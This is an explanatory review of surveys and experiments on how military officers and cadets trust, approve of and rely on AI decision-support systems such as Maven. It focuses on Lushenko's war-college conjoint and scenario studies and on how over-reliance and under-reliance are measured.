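# Surveys and experiments on military officers' trust in AI decision support

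## What does it mean for an officer to trust a machine's advice, and how is it measured?

An AI decision support system is software that offers a person an identification, a forecast or a recommended action, which the person may accept or reject. Armed forces use such systems for many purposes, including finding targets. One of the best documented is the Maven Smart System, built by Palantir for the US military. An officer using Maven watches live drone video in which a computer-vision model has drawn a yellow box around a vehicle to mark it as a possible target. When she selects the vehicle, the software proposes and ranks aircraft or other weapons that could hit it, showing the time each would take, its distance and its fuel needs. *What Is Maven Smart System, and What Does It Do?*, an explainer from the Washington research institute CSIS, takes these steps from the Pentagon's own demonstrations.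 The officer can order the strike from the same screen, or she can look at the video again and reject the identification if, for example, she decides that the vehicle is a water tanker.

Maven helped the United States strike more than 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours of its 2026 war on Iran, according to CSIS, which puts the number of users at roughly 80,000. In October 2026 the Marine Corps opened the system to all its commands (Terrill, 2026, *US Marine Corps makes Maven available service-wide*). NATO has bought a version, and both sides in Ukraine use AI to process data and select targets, according to Chatham House's *The Iran war highlights the creeping use of AI in warfare* (2026). *What is Human in Judgment?* (Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin, 2026) also lists systems that route forces, allocate supplies, set priorities for medical care and propose courses of action. Admiral Brad Cooper,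 who heads US Central Command, has said that a human always makes the final decision on what to strike (Harding, 2026, *AI at war in Iran*). That decision is a safeguard only if the human can tell good advice from bad, and critics at a Washington hearing warned that targeting may move faster than humans can check it (Oliverio, 2026, *AI military targeting may move faster than humans can authenticate, critics warn*).

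### Trust, approval and reliance

*Trust in Automation* (Lee and See, 2004) gives the standard definition of trust, which is the attitude that an agent will help a person reach a goal when the outcome is uncertain and the person is vulnerable. Studies of officers can more practically use a narrower definition, which treats trust as a person's stated belief that a system will reliably perform as expected.

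Approval is support for adopting a system, and an officer can approve of a system without trusting it. *AI, trust, and the war room* (Lushenko, 2026) quotes a senior US officer who wrote "I will never fully trust AI, no matter how good it is" but accepted that AI is a big part of the military's future.

Reliance is what a person does with the advice, whether they follow, change or reject it. An officer may rely on a system she distrusts because her commander has ordered its use, or because nothing else will give an answer in time. Researchers do not always separate what officers believe about a system from what they do with its advice. Lushenko defines trust as a decision to use a technology, based on the perception that it will perform reliably. His five-point scale, from strong distrust to strong trust, measures only the perception.

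Trust in automation is only loosely linked to reliance on it. Lee and See held that people tend to rely on automation they trust and to reject automation they do not. But Patton and Wickens (2024), in *The relationship of trust and dependence*, reviewed the studies that correlated the two and found that the average correlation across people was quite low.

*The Relationship Between Trust, Control, and Automation Reliance in High-Demand Aviation Tasks* (Ranes, Vogl and Atchley, 2025), a study by a US Army laboratory, put 17 active-duty aviators through four trials of a simulated flying task. They had to do several jobs at once and could use automation for four of them; it was reliable 70% or 90% of the time. They also filled in questionnaires on their general readiness to trust technology and their trust in this system. Neither score predicted how much they used the automation, but their use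 varied with the type of job and the workload. The result counts against a strong link between trust and use, but with only 17 people, a modest link could easily have gone unnoticed.

People will also follow an adviser they rate poorly. In *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?*, Jones, Wong and colleagues (2026) gave one group of students an AI adviser that argued for the wrong answer on four reasoning questions in a row, and showed them the correct answer each time. On a fifth question, the adviser disagreed with each student's own answer, and 61% switched to the adviser's answer. Afterwards, the group rated its reliability at 2.5 out of 7. However, each student had felt unsure about the fifth question, and the researchers estimated that about 40% would have switched by chance.

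*Show me the evidence* (2026), an experiment on AI-supported fact-checking, did find a moderate correlation between stated trust and following the AI's recommendation (r = 0.425). Oddly, the same paper reports negative correlations within its separate explanation groups. Even at face value, the overall figure means that trust accounted for only about 18% of the variation. At West Point, Kahn and colleagues found that cadets and young civilians scored almost the same on a trust scale (0.61 and 0.59 out of 1), although the cadets changed their answers after advice much less often. A survey of trust can establish what officers believe about a system, but not how many wrong targets they would accept from it.

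### Errors of following and errors of refusing

Automation bias is relying on a machine's advice, or on the absence of an alert, when the evidence at hand shows the machine is wrong. An officer commits an error of commission by approving a strike on a vehicle the software has marked as a target, although the video plainly shows a water tanker. A watch officer commits an error of omission by overlooking an approaching aircraft's track on the radar display because the software raised no alert.

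The words "evidence at hand" matter because an officer who follows wrong advice that nobody could have checked has made a mistake, but the mistake does not indicate bias. *Examining human reliance on artificial intelligence in decision making* (Pearson, Dror and colleagues, 2026) defines automation bias more broadly, as a tendency to favor a technological source over one's own judgment. Under that definition, an officer who rightly defers to a better sensor would count as biased.

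Algorithm aversion is the opposite error, in which a person rejects a machine's advice even though it is right, or at least as good as the alternative. Kahn and colleagues give the example of the USS *Vincennes*, the American cruiser that shot down an Iranian airliner in 1988. In their account, the ship's Aegis combat system correctly identified the aircraft as civilian, but the crew, under extreme stress, overrode it.

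Calibrated trust rises and falls with the system's reliability. It is hard to achieve because people stop checking a system that works well. Kahn and colleagues cite a 2016 review by David Lyell and Enrico Coiera, which found that people made more automation-bias errors with software that was constantly accurate than with software whose accuracy varied. Calibration also needs feedback. When Jones and colleagues withheld the correct answers, students switched to the answer of a consistently wrong adviser 48% of the time and to that of a consistently right one 38% of the time. In war, officers may learn late, or never, that a target was the wrong one.

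### Four kinds of evidence

Attitude surveys are the simplest way to measure trust. Researchers ask officers whether they agree that AI is more accurate than people, for example, or that their service should adopt it, and compare the answers across ranks, services or countries. With a well-drawn sample, a survey can show how common a view is. But respondents can see what the questions are about, and officers whose instructors warn against blind faith in machines may give the answer that sounds professional instead of their own view.

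In a conjoint experiment, it is harder for respondents to spot what is being tested. The researcher asks each respondent to rate a series of invented systems, each with a random combination of features such as purpose, precision and degree of human control. Because the features are combined at random, any difference in average rating between systems with and without human control is due to that control, apart from sampling error. Suppose that, on a scale from 0 to 1, systems with human control have an average rating of 0.70 and fully autonomous ones 0.60, averaged across their other features. Those averages are called marginal means, and the difference of 0.10 is the effect of human control, called an average marginal component effect. Lushenko used this design at two US war colleges.

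The method isolates the factors that change a rating, but it measures only ratings. Random pairing also produces some implausible systems, such as a communications relay that causes civilian deaths, and these count as much in the average as the plausible ones.

Advice-taking experiments record what people do. In a design psychologists call a judge-advisor system, a person answers a question, receives advice and may then change the answer. Kahn and colleagues used this design at West Point with pictures of aircraft. The experimenter knows the right answer and decides when the advice will be wrong, and so can observe automation bias and algorithm aversion as they happen. But the setting is artificial, because participants work alone at a screen for a few minutes, with no lives at stake and no superior waiting for an answer.

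In wargames and exercises, officers work in a staff for hours or days, and observers can see who queries the software, who checks its output and who passes it up the chain unchecked. But the groups are few and differ in many ways at once, and a plan for an imaginary campaign has no correct answer to score it against. CSIS reports that in the US 18th Airborne Corps' exercises of 2023 and 2024, about 20 people using Maven matched the performance of a targeting cell that had needed more than 2,000 in the Iraq war. That comparison measures output and doesn't show how often those 20 people accepted a bad recommendation.

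### Counting over-reliance and under-reliance

In an invented example, an officer classifies 100 aircraft as friendly or enemy. For each one, she gives an answer, sees the software's answer, and then confirms or changes her own. Her first answer is right for 70 aircraft, and the software's answer is right for 75.

| | Advice right | Advice wrong |
|---|---|---|
| **First answer right** | 55 trials | 15 trials |
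| **First answer wrong** | 20 trials | 10 trials |

Over-reliance is the share of trials with a right first answer and wrong advice in which the officer switches to the advice. If she switches in 3 of 15 such trials, over-reliance is 20%. Under-reliance is the share of trials with a wrong first answer and right advice in which she keeps her answer. If she keeps it in 12 of 20 such trials, under-reliance is 60%. *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (Raees and Papangelis, 2026), a review of 22 experiments, instead describes how often people correctly keep their own answer, called relative self-reliance (here 80%), and how often they correctly switch to the advice, called relative AI reliance (here 40%).

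The remaining 65 trials show neither. When she and the software are both right, she confirms her answer, and nobody can tell whether she weighed the advice or ignored it. When both are wrong, she probably confirms it too, but she made the error before she saw any advice. *Biased Minds Meet Biased AI* (2025) makes the same point about advice that matches the first answer.

Counting those trials anyway distorts the result badly. Suppose she never changes an answer the software agrees with. Her final answers then match the advice in 76 of 100 trials, which looks like heavy dependence, but 65 of those answers matched before she saw the advice. A researcher who treated every unchanged answer after right advice as a rejection would record 67 rejections in 75 trials, although she rejected the advice in only 12. Her final answers are right in 75 trials, which is five more than her first answers and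 no better than the software alone. She would have scored 90 if she had accepted the advice only when it was right.

This arithmetic requires the person's first answer, which *A Decision Theoretic Framework for Measuring AI Reliance* (2024) assumes is known. Pearson and colleagues, who include a co-author at Britain's Defence Science and Technology Laboratory, did not collect first answers. They asked 295 people recruited online to sort real faces from synthetic ones, with guidance shown from the start. People who saw AI guidance agreed with it on 30.5 of 40 faces when it was right and on 17.9 of 40 when it was wrong. An earlier group without guidance was right 67% of the time, so on a rough comparison people would have given about 13 of those wrong answers unaided, and the advice accounts for perhaps five.

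Maven draws its box before the officer has formed a view, whereas these experiments ask for an answer before showing the machine's advice. That first answer lets researchers measure reliance, but giving it may also make people stick to it. If so, the experiments would understate automation bias in the field.

### Cadets, field-grade officers and war colleges

Lay people took part in 20 of the 22 experiments that Raees and Papangelis reviewed, so studies of military personnel are useful even when the participants are students. Cadets are students training to become officers, and those at the US Military Academy at West Point graduate as second lieutenants. In the US Army, lieutenants and captains are junior officers, whose work is mostly tactical, meaning that it concerns single engagements. Majors, lieutenant colonels and colonels are field-grade officers, who run larger units and staffs.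 Many of them plan campaigns, which is the operational level of command.

War colleges prepare experienced officers, mostly lieutenant colonels, colonels and their naval equivalents, for senior posts that deal with strategic questions of whether and how to wage war. The American services draw their generals and admirals from this group. War-college students may later decide which software a force adopts, and cadets may later use it, but neither group is quite the same as the captains who use it now.

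### Three readings and what they predict

Officers' attitudes may reflect principled resistance, a refusal to hand a decision to a machine however well it performs. Pfaff (2023) argues in *Trusting AI* that officers who cede functions to systems they cannot explain may also cede some of the profession's authority to outsiders, which could explain such resistance. Pfaff's remedy is to teach officers about AI. Greater accuracy alone would not remove the worry. If resistance is principled, raising a system's accuracy from 80% to 99% should not change officers' willingness to use it, so under-reliance would stay high. The stakes should matter little once officers believe a decision belongs to a person, and oversight should help only where it hands the decision back to one.

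Automation bias implies nearly the opposite. Officers would often rely on the software too much, and more so as it improved, because a long run of good advice discourages checking. High stakes would do little to prevent this and might make it worse when officers are also rushed and overloaded. Ranes and colleagues did find that aviators followed the automation's prompts more often under heavier workload, though doing so may have been sensible. Formal oversight would also help less than expected, because a second officer who reviews the strike on the same screen is liable to repeat the error.

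Conditional trust depends on the task, the stakes, the oversight or the person. It should rise with accuracy, fall when the task is lethal or mistakes have worse consequences, and rise when a person or an outside body oversees the system. This reading is easy to satisfy, because almost any survey in which answers vary will fit it unless researchers predict the direction of each effect beforehand, as Lushenko did with nine hypotheses. Conditional trust also need not be calibrated. An officer may trust a system more because Congress has approved it, even though the approval has not made the software more accurate.

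The readings are compatible because they are partly about different things. Conditional trust is mainly a claim about what officers believe, which surveys and conjoint experiments can test, while automation bias is a claim about what they do. A colonel can sincerely report that she would trust only a precise system under human control, and still approve the wrong vehicle as a target at the end of a long shift. A survey that finds careful, conditional trust among officers therefore does not test whether they are prone to automation bias.

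## Which features of an AI system raise or lower senior officers' trust?

The most detailed evidence on what senior officers say they would trust comes from a conjoint experiment. In October 2023 Lushenko, who teaches at the US Army War College, surveyed officers there and at the Naval War College. Most were between 36 and 55 years old. Nearly 100 gave usable answers, and each rated nine hypothetical AI systems, for a total of more than 800 ratings.

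### Nine imaginary systems

Officers first read about a large war in which the Army was using a new AI technology against an enemy of similar strength. They then read a description of one system and its results, which the survey software had assembled at random from nine features. Lushenko varied the platform (ground, air or space), the purpose (strikes, intelligence collection, relaying communications or protection), the precision (moderate, substantial or maximum) and the autonomy (manual, fully autonomous or "mixed-initiative", in which a person keeps some control).

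Two features were the number of civilians killed and the number of friendly soldiers saved, both in bands such as 0–2, 20–22 and 200–220. The remaining features were the contribution to the mission (low, medium or high), the regulation (none, American or international) and another country that had adopted the technology (China, Russia, France, Turkey, Israel or Saudi Arabia).

After each description, officers rated their trust in the system from 1 to 5. Lushenko rescaled the answers to run from 0 to 1, so the midpoint of 3 became 0.5. Multiplying an average by four and adding one converts it back to the original scale.

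Lushenko registered the study in advance, included an attention check and treated completion times under one minute or over ten minutes as signs of inattention. He also showed officers one description twice, before and after the nine others. The two answers agreed 87% of the time, more often than they would have if officers had been clicking at random.

### How to read an effect

*Causal Inference in Conjoint Analysis* (Hainmueller, Hopkins and Yamamoto, 2013) introduced the average marginal component effect, the measure that Lushenko uses. When the software draws every feature independently, the effect is the difference between two average ratings. Systems with maximum precision averaged 0.70 and those with moderate precision 0.59, so the effect of maximum precision compared with moderate precision is +0.11.

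Lushenko estimated all the effects at once with a linear regression of this form:

rating = a + b₁ × (maximum precision) + b₂ × (full autonomy) + … + error

Each term in brackets equals 1 if the system has that feature and 0 if it does not. The regression leaves out one option per feature as the reference, and each coefficient b is the average difference from that reference. Lushenko widened the margins of error because a generally trusting officer will tend to rate all nine systems highly.

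In Lushenko's study, the effect of full autonomy on trust is −0.09 relative to mixed-initiative control, the option officers trusted most. The drop in trust would be smaller relative to manual control.

Officers rated profiles here, and Hainmueller and colleagues read effects on ratings as the expected change in the rating. Lushenko describes the effects as changes in the "probability" of trust, which would be right if officers had chosen between two profiles. An effect of +0.11 therefore means that the rating rises by 0.44 points on the five-point scale, not that 11 more officers in every 100 trust the system. For comparison, in Hainmueller and colleagues' experiment on presidential candidates, an Ivy League education had an effect of +0.13 on a candidate's rating, compared with no degree.

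### What moved the ratings

The table lists the main effects. The p-value is the probability of a result at least this extreme if the feature made no difference.

| Change in the system | Effect (0–1 scale) | Effect in points (1–5 scale) | p-value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Highest civilian deaths instead of 0–2 | −0.31 | −1.2 | below 0.001 |
| Maximum instead of moderate precision | +0.11 | +0.4 | below 0.001 |
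| Full autonomy instead of mixed-initiative | −0.09 | −0.4 | below 0.001 |
| International regulation instead of none | +0.09 | +0.4 | below 0.01 |
| Intelligence collection instead of strikes | +0.07 | +0.3 | below 0.05 |
| High instead of medium mission contribution | +0.05 | +0.2 | below 0.05 |
| Protection instead of strikes | +0.05 | +0.2 | below 0.10 |
| Different platform or different foreign adopter | none detected | none detected | – |

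Civilian deaths had by far the largest effect. Trust in systems in the highest band of deaths averaged 0.47, or 2.9 on the original scale, the only average Lushenko reports that is below the midpoint. Adding back the 0.31 difference gives about 0.78, or 4.1, for systems that killed 0–2 civilians. Most of the other averages fall between about 0.59 (3.4), for fully autonomous systems, and 0.70 (3.8), for the most precise. These averages look like mild trust, although Lushenko concluded in *Trust but verify* (2024), his first account of these data, that officers "question the merits of human-machine teaming".

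The size of an effect depends on how far apart the options are, and the casualty bands covered a very wide range. The results therefore don't show that officers care three times as much about civilian deaths as about autonomy.

It is also unclear how much of the −0.31 reflects trust. Trust in Lushenko's sense concerns how a system will perform, but his descriptions state the results, which an officer considering a real recommendation would not yet know. An officer who reads that a system killed hundreds of civilians does not have to predict its performance, so a low rating may simply express disapproval.

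Precision made the most difference at the highest level. Systems with substantial precision averaged 0.62, only 0.03 above those with moderate precision, and the margins of error overlap. Going from substantial to maximum precision added 0.08. Civilians also respond to information about accuracy. Peace Research Center Prague's *Does the public support the usage of autonomous weapons?* describes a survey experiment in the United States, Brazil, Germany and China. Information about targeting risks changed support for autonomous weapons in similar ways across the four countries.

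Officers trusted mixed-initiative systems most, with an average score of 0.68, and fully autonomous systems least, at 0.59. Manual systems fell in between and were statistically different from both. Officers did not simply want as much human control as possible, or manual systems should have ranked first.

Officers showed no clear preference for international over US oversight, although Lushenko emphasizes international oversight. Systems under international regulation averaged 0.67 and those under US regulation 0.66, a difference well within the margin of error. Systems with no regulation averaged about 0.58, so having any regulator at all was probably what mattered.

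Lushenko asked officers about congressional approval after they had rated the systems, instead of varying it at random like the nine features. Officers who favored such approval trusted the systems more, by 0.14 (p below 0.10). This correlation between two opinions held by the same people does not establish that a vote in Congress would raise trust. Lushenko suggests that political approval may help to shield commanders from blame when something goes wrong.

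Saving soldiers raised trust, but less than killing civilians lowered it. Systems that saved only 0–2 soldiers averaged 0.58 on trust. Lushenko also looked at human costs and mission success together and found that officers had less trust in systems that killed more than 20–22 civilians, however much the systems contributed to the mission.

Two of Lushenko's nine predictions failed. He expected officers to put more trust in ground-based systems, because ground combat is so vivid, and in technology that rivals had also adopted, because of fears of an arms race. Neither feature had a detectable effect. Virtually all officers recognized China and Russia as adversaries, but the software divided the ratings among six countries, leaving only about 140 per country, so the study could have missed a small effect.

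### Can better performance make up for lost human control?

If officers' resistance is principled, no gain in performance should make up for the loss of human control. One way to check is to start with a single system and add up the effects of changing its features. Lushenko's reference system is an airborne strike system with moderate precision and mixed-initiative control. It kills 0–2 civilians, saves 0–2 soldiers, makes a medium contribution to the mission and has no regulator. The study's averages imply that an officer would rate it at roughly 0.60.

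| Step | Effect | Rating (0–1) | Rating (1–5) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reference system | – | 0.60 | 3.4 |
| Make it fully autonomous | −0.09 | 0.51 | 3.0 |
| Raise precision to maximum | +0.11 | 0.62 | 3.5 |
| Add international regulation | +0.09 | 0.71 | 3.8 |
| Raise mission contribution to high | +0.05 | 0.76 | 4.0 |
| Raise civilian deaths to the highest band | −0.31 | 0.45 | 2.8 |

On these figures, maximum precision raises trust by about as much as full autonomy lowers it. The gain is 0.02 larger than the loss, but that difference is too small to mean anything because each of the averages behind it has a margin of error of about 0.03. An improvement from moderate to substantial precision would not be enough to offset full autonomy.

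In practice, a more precise weapon should also kill fewer civilians, but Lushenko varied precision and civilian deaths separately. The +0.11 for precision therefore excludes any effect of the lives it saves. If officers counted both, performance could far outweigh autonomy. All else being equal, a fully autonomous system that killed almost no civilians would score about 0.22 higher than a mixed-initiative one with the highest civilian deaths.

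Adding effects in this way assumes that each feature has the same effect regardless of the other features. Lushenko's own results cast doubt on this. When he looked at autonomy and purpose together, full autonomy in strikes had an effect of −0.12 (p < 0.01). Mixed-initiative systems for intelligence, communications and protection had effects of 0.10 or 0.11.

The −0.12 most likely means that a fully autonomous strike system scores 0.12 lower than a mixed-initiative one, because strikes and mixed-initiative control are both reference options. In that case, maximum precision almost makes up for the loss. But the −0.12 could also be an extra penalty, added to the drop that full autonomy causes in other uses. With four equally common purposes, full autonomy would then lower the score by about 0.18 in strikes and 0.06 in other uses, and precision alone would fall well short of making up for the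 loss in strikes. More generally, *Causal Interaction in Factorial Experiments* notes that the relative size of conventional interaction effects depends on the choice of baseline.

Even if the first reading is right, the sum does not show whether officers' resistance is principled. The best test would be whether precision raises trust in systems that are already fully autonomous, and the average effect of precision is not enough to tell. If precision made no difference to trust in the third of systems that were fully autonomous and added 0.165 for the rest, the average effect would still be 0.11. Lushenko's article reports the interaction of autonomy with purpose, but not with precision.

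Another conjoint study shows that an average effect can obscure opposite effects in different groups. In *Improving the External Validity of Conjoint Analysis*, De la Cuesta, Egami and Imai reanalyzed an experiment on American political candidates that had found almost no effect of gender in races for Congress. The original study gave every combination of traits the same weight. When they weighted the candidates to resemble real members of Congress, women had a disadvantage as Republicans and an advantage as Democrats.

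Lushenko also gave all combinations of features equal weight. He argues that odd combinations approximate the uncertainty of military planning, which AI's opacity makes worse. That is a fair reason for testing officers on unfamiliar systems, but it doesn't make the average a good guide to their trust in the systems they will get.

The averages may also hide disagreement among officers. Bansak, Hainmueller and colleagues (2019), in *Conjoint Survey Experiments*, note that a feature may have a large effect on some respondents and little or none on others. The lower average score for fully autonomous systems could come from mild unease among all the officers or from flat refusal by a few. If about 13% of the officers always gave these systems the lowest score, and the rest rated them the same as mixed-initiative ones, that would be enough to produce the whole gap.

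Lushenko's data could help distinguish these cases. Bansak and colleagues note that ratings let researchers identify people who reject every profile, which a forced choice between two profiles does not. Each officer saw about three fully autonomous systems. A crude but useful test of principled resistance would be to count the officers who gave the lowest score to every fully autonomous system they saw, including the very precise ones.

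The results suggest that most senior officers do not reject autonomous systems regardless of performance. Fully autonomous systems still averaged 3.4 out of 5 for trust, and one officer wrote that he would want precision above 95% in strike systems with no human to hold accountable, a standard that a machine could meet. A minority may well reject autonomous systems however well they perform. Some officers may also believe that an autonomous system is reliable but still think that a person should make the decision. They could honestly give it a 4 for trust and vote against buying it.

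### How much can nearly 100 officers establish?

In *Trust but verify*, Lushenko says he used a convenience sample, which does not represent the US military as a whole or even the Army and Navy. The 2026 article makes the narrower claim that the officers are representative of those who attend the two colleges. A convenience sample cannot guarantee that either, because officers already interested in AI may have been more willing to answer.

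Lushenko argues that the sample is nevertheless a hard test of trust in AI because these officers should be especially likely to distrust it. They are older, have decades of service, and belong to organizations that tend to be wary of technology that threatens established missions. This is plausible, but it applies to senior officers in general, and those who chose to take part may differ from those who did not.

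The number of ratings can make the study look larger than it is. Nine ratings from one officer are good evidence of how that officer weighs different features, but much weaker evidence of how other officers do. Lushenko's correction for repeated ratings works well when there are many respondents. Hainmueller and colleagues recommend it for typical surveys, which have at least several hundred respondents, and suggest that resampling whole respondents may work better with fewer. With fewer than 100 officers, the true uncertainty may be somewhat larger than the published margins.

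This matters little for precision, full autonomy and civilian deaths, where the p-values are below 0.001. The effects of precision and autonomy also stay the same when Lushenko controls for officers' other characteristics. The effect of international regulation looks fairly reliable too, at 0.10 after the same adjustment.

The smaller effects are less certain. Lushenko counts a result as statistically significant if its p-value is below 0.10, whereas many researchers require 0.05. The nine features involve at least 22 comparisons with a reference option, so even if no feature mattered, we would expect about two comparisons to pass the 0.10 threshold by chance. The effect of protection (+0.05) and the correlation with support for congressional approval (+0.14) are significant only at the 0.10 level. High mission contribution and intelligence collection have lower p-values, but I would not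 be surprised if a larger sample changed either estimate noticeably.

Lushenko surveyed the officers in October 2023 and acknowledges that their answers cannot show how trust changes as the technology matures. Officers who have since used a system like Maven in a war, or seen one fail, may have firmer views than those who were asked to imagine one.

### From an Army technology to strategic decisions

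Lushenko presents the study as evidence about AI in strategic decisions, such as whether to escalate a crisis, but the officers read about a new technology that Army forces were using in a war already under way. The options included aerial platforms, strikes and communications relays, and no description mentioned advice to a president or a senior commander. In *Trust but verify*, Lushenko described the same answers as evidence about trust in AI "on the battlefield".

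He bases the wider reading mainly on the officers' job, which is to turn tactical operations into campaigns that serve strategic aims, such as deterring an enemy or ending a war. They may therefore apply the same criteria at every level. He adds that ground forces are decisive in a large war between major powers, which gives an Army technology strategic importance. He also cites a study by Miron and colleagues of senior British officers who, by his account, drew on similar factors when they judged AI for tactical, operational and strategic decisions. However, it was published as a study of human augmentation, so it may be only a loose match.

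The argument is reasonable for some features. A colonel who wants a person to keep some control over a strike will probably want the same in a decision about whether to go to war. The argument is much harder to apply to other features. Precision has a clear meaning for a weapon, which hits its target or misses, but it is not obvious what it would mean for software that recommends an armistice. The number of civilian deaths that would follow from such a recommendation also couldn't be known in advance, because it would depend on what the enemy did next.

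Lushenko cites research in which service members distinguished between AI on the battlefield and AI in the war room. He takes this as a sign that they think carefully about what a technology is for, but it is also a reason to doubt that one set of ratings applies to both uses. He accepts that other researchers may disagree with him and suggests that they add scenarios about deterrence or ending a war to his survey.

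The same caution applies to AI decision support more generally. The mixed-initiative option is the closest to software that recommends an action and leaves the decision to an officer, but the officers judged even this option from a short list of features and results. They never saw a recommendation or had to decide whether to follow one.

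## Do rank and level of command change trust?

Lushenko (2023) also surveyed officers at the Army and Naval War Colleges in October 2023, the same places and month as the conjoint experiment. The survey specified whether an AI system was working on tactical or strategic decisions. He published the results in the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists* as *AI and the future of warfare*.

### Four kinds of AI-enabled warfare

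Lushenko randomly gave each officer one of five short scenarios about a military technology that uses AI. Four specified the level of decision (tactical or strategic) and the type of oversight (human or machine). The fifth, the baseline, specified neither. Officers then rated their trust in the technology and their support for it from 1 to 5.

The four combinations correspond to four kinds of warfare. In centaur warfare, a term from the defense analyst Paul Scharre, AI helps with tactical decisions and humans stay in control. For example, software might identify an enemy arms cache and leave an officer to decide whether to destroy it. In minotaur warfare, a machine directs people in combat, such as soldiers on patrol or warship crews. In mosaic warfare, AI works on strategy under human supervision, for instance by predicting what an enemy will do or planning supplies for a long campaign.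 In singleton warfare, also called the "AI general", a machine has wide freedom to direct the war itself. AI decision support systems belong to centaur and mosaic warfare, because a person still makes the decision.

This design can separate the effect of the level of decision from the effect of oversight. Minotaur and singleton systems differ only in level, so any difference between their ratings is due to level, apart from chance. Centaur and minotaur systems differ only in oversight. However, the design has low precision because each officer rates only one scenario, so 100 respondents provide only 20 for each scenario. Officers in the conjoint experiment each rated nine systems.

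### What the officers trusted and what they supported

| Kind of warfare | Level | Oversight | Trust | Support |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Centaur | Tactical | Human | Higher than for singleton | Lower than for minotaur |
| Minotaur | Tactical | Machine | Higher than for singleton | Highest of the four, within about 6.5% of the baseline |
| Mosaic | Strategic | Human | 10.5% below the baseline | Lower than for minotaur |
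| Singleton | Strategic | Machine | Lowest of the four, 18.8% below the baseline | 18.3% below the baseline |

Lushenko concludes that officers consistently prefer human control. The trust ratings for strategic AI also suggest this, because officers rated mosaic systems higher than singleton systems, and the two differ only in oversight. But the difference may be small. If the baseline group's average was 3.0, for example, trust would be about 2.7 for mosaic systems and 2.4 for singleton ones. Lushenko also tested each kind against the baseline but didn't test them against each other. For mosaic systems, the drop in the average rating was statistically significant, but the estimated change in the probability of trust was not.

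The baseline is also hard to interpret because officers who read no details had to fill them in. Many may have pictured something familiar, such as the Reaper drone, which can fly on autopilot but leaves targeting decisions to people. If so, the 10.5% drop would mean that officers trusted supervised AI less in strategy than in the work they already knew, not that human supervision had lowered their trust.

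Support ratings give the clearest sign that the level of decision matters. Minotaur and singleton systems both put a machine in charge, but at different levels of decision. Support for singleton systems was 18.3% below the baseline average, while support for minotaur systems was at most about 6.5% below it. Lushenko likens this to the view of Kenneth Payne, a professor at King's College London, that armed robots will be superb fighters but poor strategists.

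In the same ratings, officers supported minotaur systems more than centaur systems, which also work on tactical decisions but keep a human in charge. This result does not fit a general preference for human control. Lushenko's explanation is that officers may expect machines to shorten the time between finding a target and striking it.

Another possibility is that officers understood machine oversight in different ways. Lushenko's article applies the idea both to weapons that attack targets without human involvement and to machines that command human troops, and an officer could easily welcome one and reject the other. Specialists also disagree about minotaur warfare. Lushenko's survey treats it as tactical, but in Lushenko, Sparrow and Henschke's *AI, Trust, Culture, and the Military (Part 2)*, an Army War College podcast, the philosopher Adam Henschke says that its AI is much more likely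 to make strategic decisions than to decide whom to kill.

The apparent effect of level also complicates the argument in Lushenko's conjoint article that officers' attitudes probably carry over from tactics to strategy. The two would be compatible if officers judge AI by the same criteria at every level but start with less trust in AI that makes strategy. A conjoint experiment could test this by varying the level of the decision along with precision, autonomy and the other features.

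### Approving of a system without trusting it

Officers supported minotaur systems more than they trusted them, and the difference was statistically significant. Lushenko calls this a "trust paradox" and suggests that officers may feel obliged to embrace forms of warfare against their own preferences. In the podcast, he blames military culture, in which senior leaders present AI as a game-changing technology that the United States needs in order to stay ahead of its enemies.

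The gap between trust and support may not be a contradiction, because support also depends on the alternatives and on what rivals are doing. An officer may doubt that a system is ready and still want her service to adopt it so that units can find its faults before a war.

Lushenko's other results do not settle which explanation is right, because they are correlations between opinions and do not show what caused the gap. Officers who feared that the United States would fall behind in an AI arms race tended to trust the systems more as well, although they might be expected to approve of systems they distrust. Officers who thought the country had a moral obligation to use such technology abroad also tended to trust the systems more. Those who believed that military force is necessary to maintain global order were more supportive of AI.

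A gap between two averages also does not show how many officers approve of a system they distrust. Suppose half of a group rates a system 4 for trust and 5 for support, and the other half rates it 3 for both. Average support is half a point higher than average trust, but nobody distrusts the system. A better measure would be the share of officers who rate the same system below 3 for trust and above 3 for support. The senior officer who accepted AI but would "never fully trust" it may be one of these officers, but one comment cannot show how common the attitude is.

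Lushenko invited every US Army chaplain to take a survey about drone strikes and found that chaplains could consider a strike legitimate but support it less. He calls this a "legitimacy paradox". It suggests that a single question about approval will not capture everything officers think about a technology.

In the West Point study by Kahn and colleagues, cadets were more enthusiastic about AI than the public was. According to the news site Defense One (2026), 87.7% of cadets saw strong beneficial applications, compared with 72.5% of the public, and 79.5% called AI exciting, compared with 61.6%. About twice as many cadets as members of the public also worried about dangerous consequences. However, cadets and young civilians had almost the same average score on the trust scale. A survey that asked only about AI's benefits would have made the cadets look much more trusting than they were.

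Lushenko raises the more alarming possibility that officers might support giving tactical AI some control over nuclear weapons even if they did not trust it. He admits that this may seem outlandish and says it needs far more testing. Officers' support for a machine that directs a patrol is weak evidence that they would accept AI control of nuclear weapons, where a single error could be catastrophic and they have much stronger reasons to insist that a human decide.

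### Do cadets trust AI more than colonels?

Lushenko argued that war-college officers were a hard test partly because he expected them to distrust AI more than junior officers, who are often called "digital natives" because they grew up with computers. In *Artificial Intelligence and U.S. Military Cadets' Attitudes About Future War*, Lushenko and Sparrow (2024) questioned the assumption that younger people will trust AI more.

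Lushenko's account of the cadet study in the podcast gives the assumption little support. He says cadets can be trained to trust minotaur warfare about as much as they already trust AI used for strategic decisions, which implies that they now trust minotaur warfare less. He adds that cadets may be "digital immigrants" as much as digital natives. In his conjoint article, he also cites the cadet study as evidence that service members do not want to hand decisions entirely to machines, and that their trust depends partly on whether AI use complies with domestic and international law.

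In the conjoint experiment, the war-college officers held views about autonomy and regulation similar to the cadets'. If cadets are about as wary as senior officers, surveying senior officers is not an especially hard test of trust in AI.

Scores from different studies cannot show whether officers or cadets trust AI more. The officers' average for mixed-initiative systems in the conjoint experiment was slightly higher than the cadets' average on Kahn and colleagues' trust scale, but the two groups rated different systems and answered different questions.

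Even if researchers asked colonels and cadets the same questions, they could not attribute a difference in trust to rank alone. A colonel is perhaps 20 years older than a cadet, has spent more time in school and may have made decisions about real strikes. Colonels are also the officers the military kept and promoted, and those who left may have had different attitudes to technology.

Education could explain some of the difference, since the war-college officers with more education trusted AI less. Lushenko takes this to mean that greater or more specialized knowledge makes officers question what AI can do. That is plausible, but years of education are a poor measure of knowledge about AI, because an officer can earn a master's degree in history without learning how a targeting model fails.

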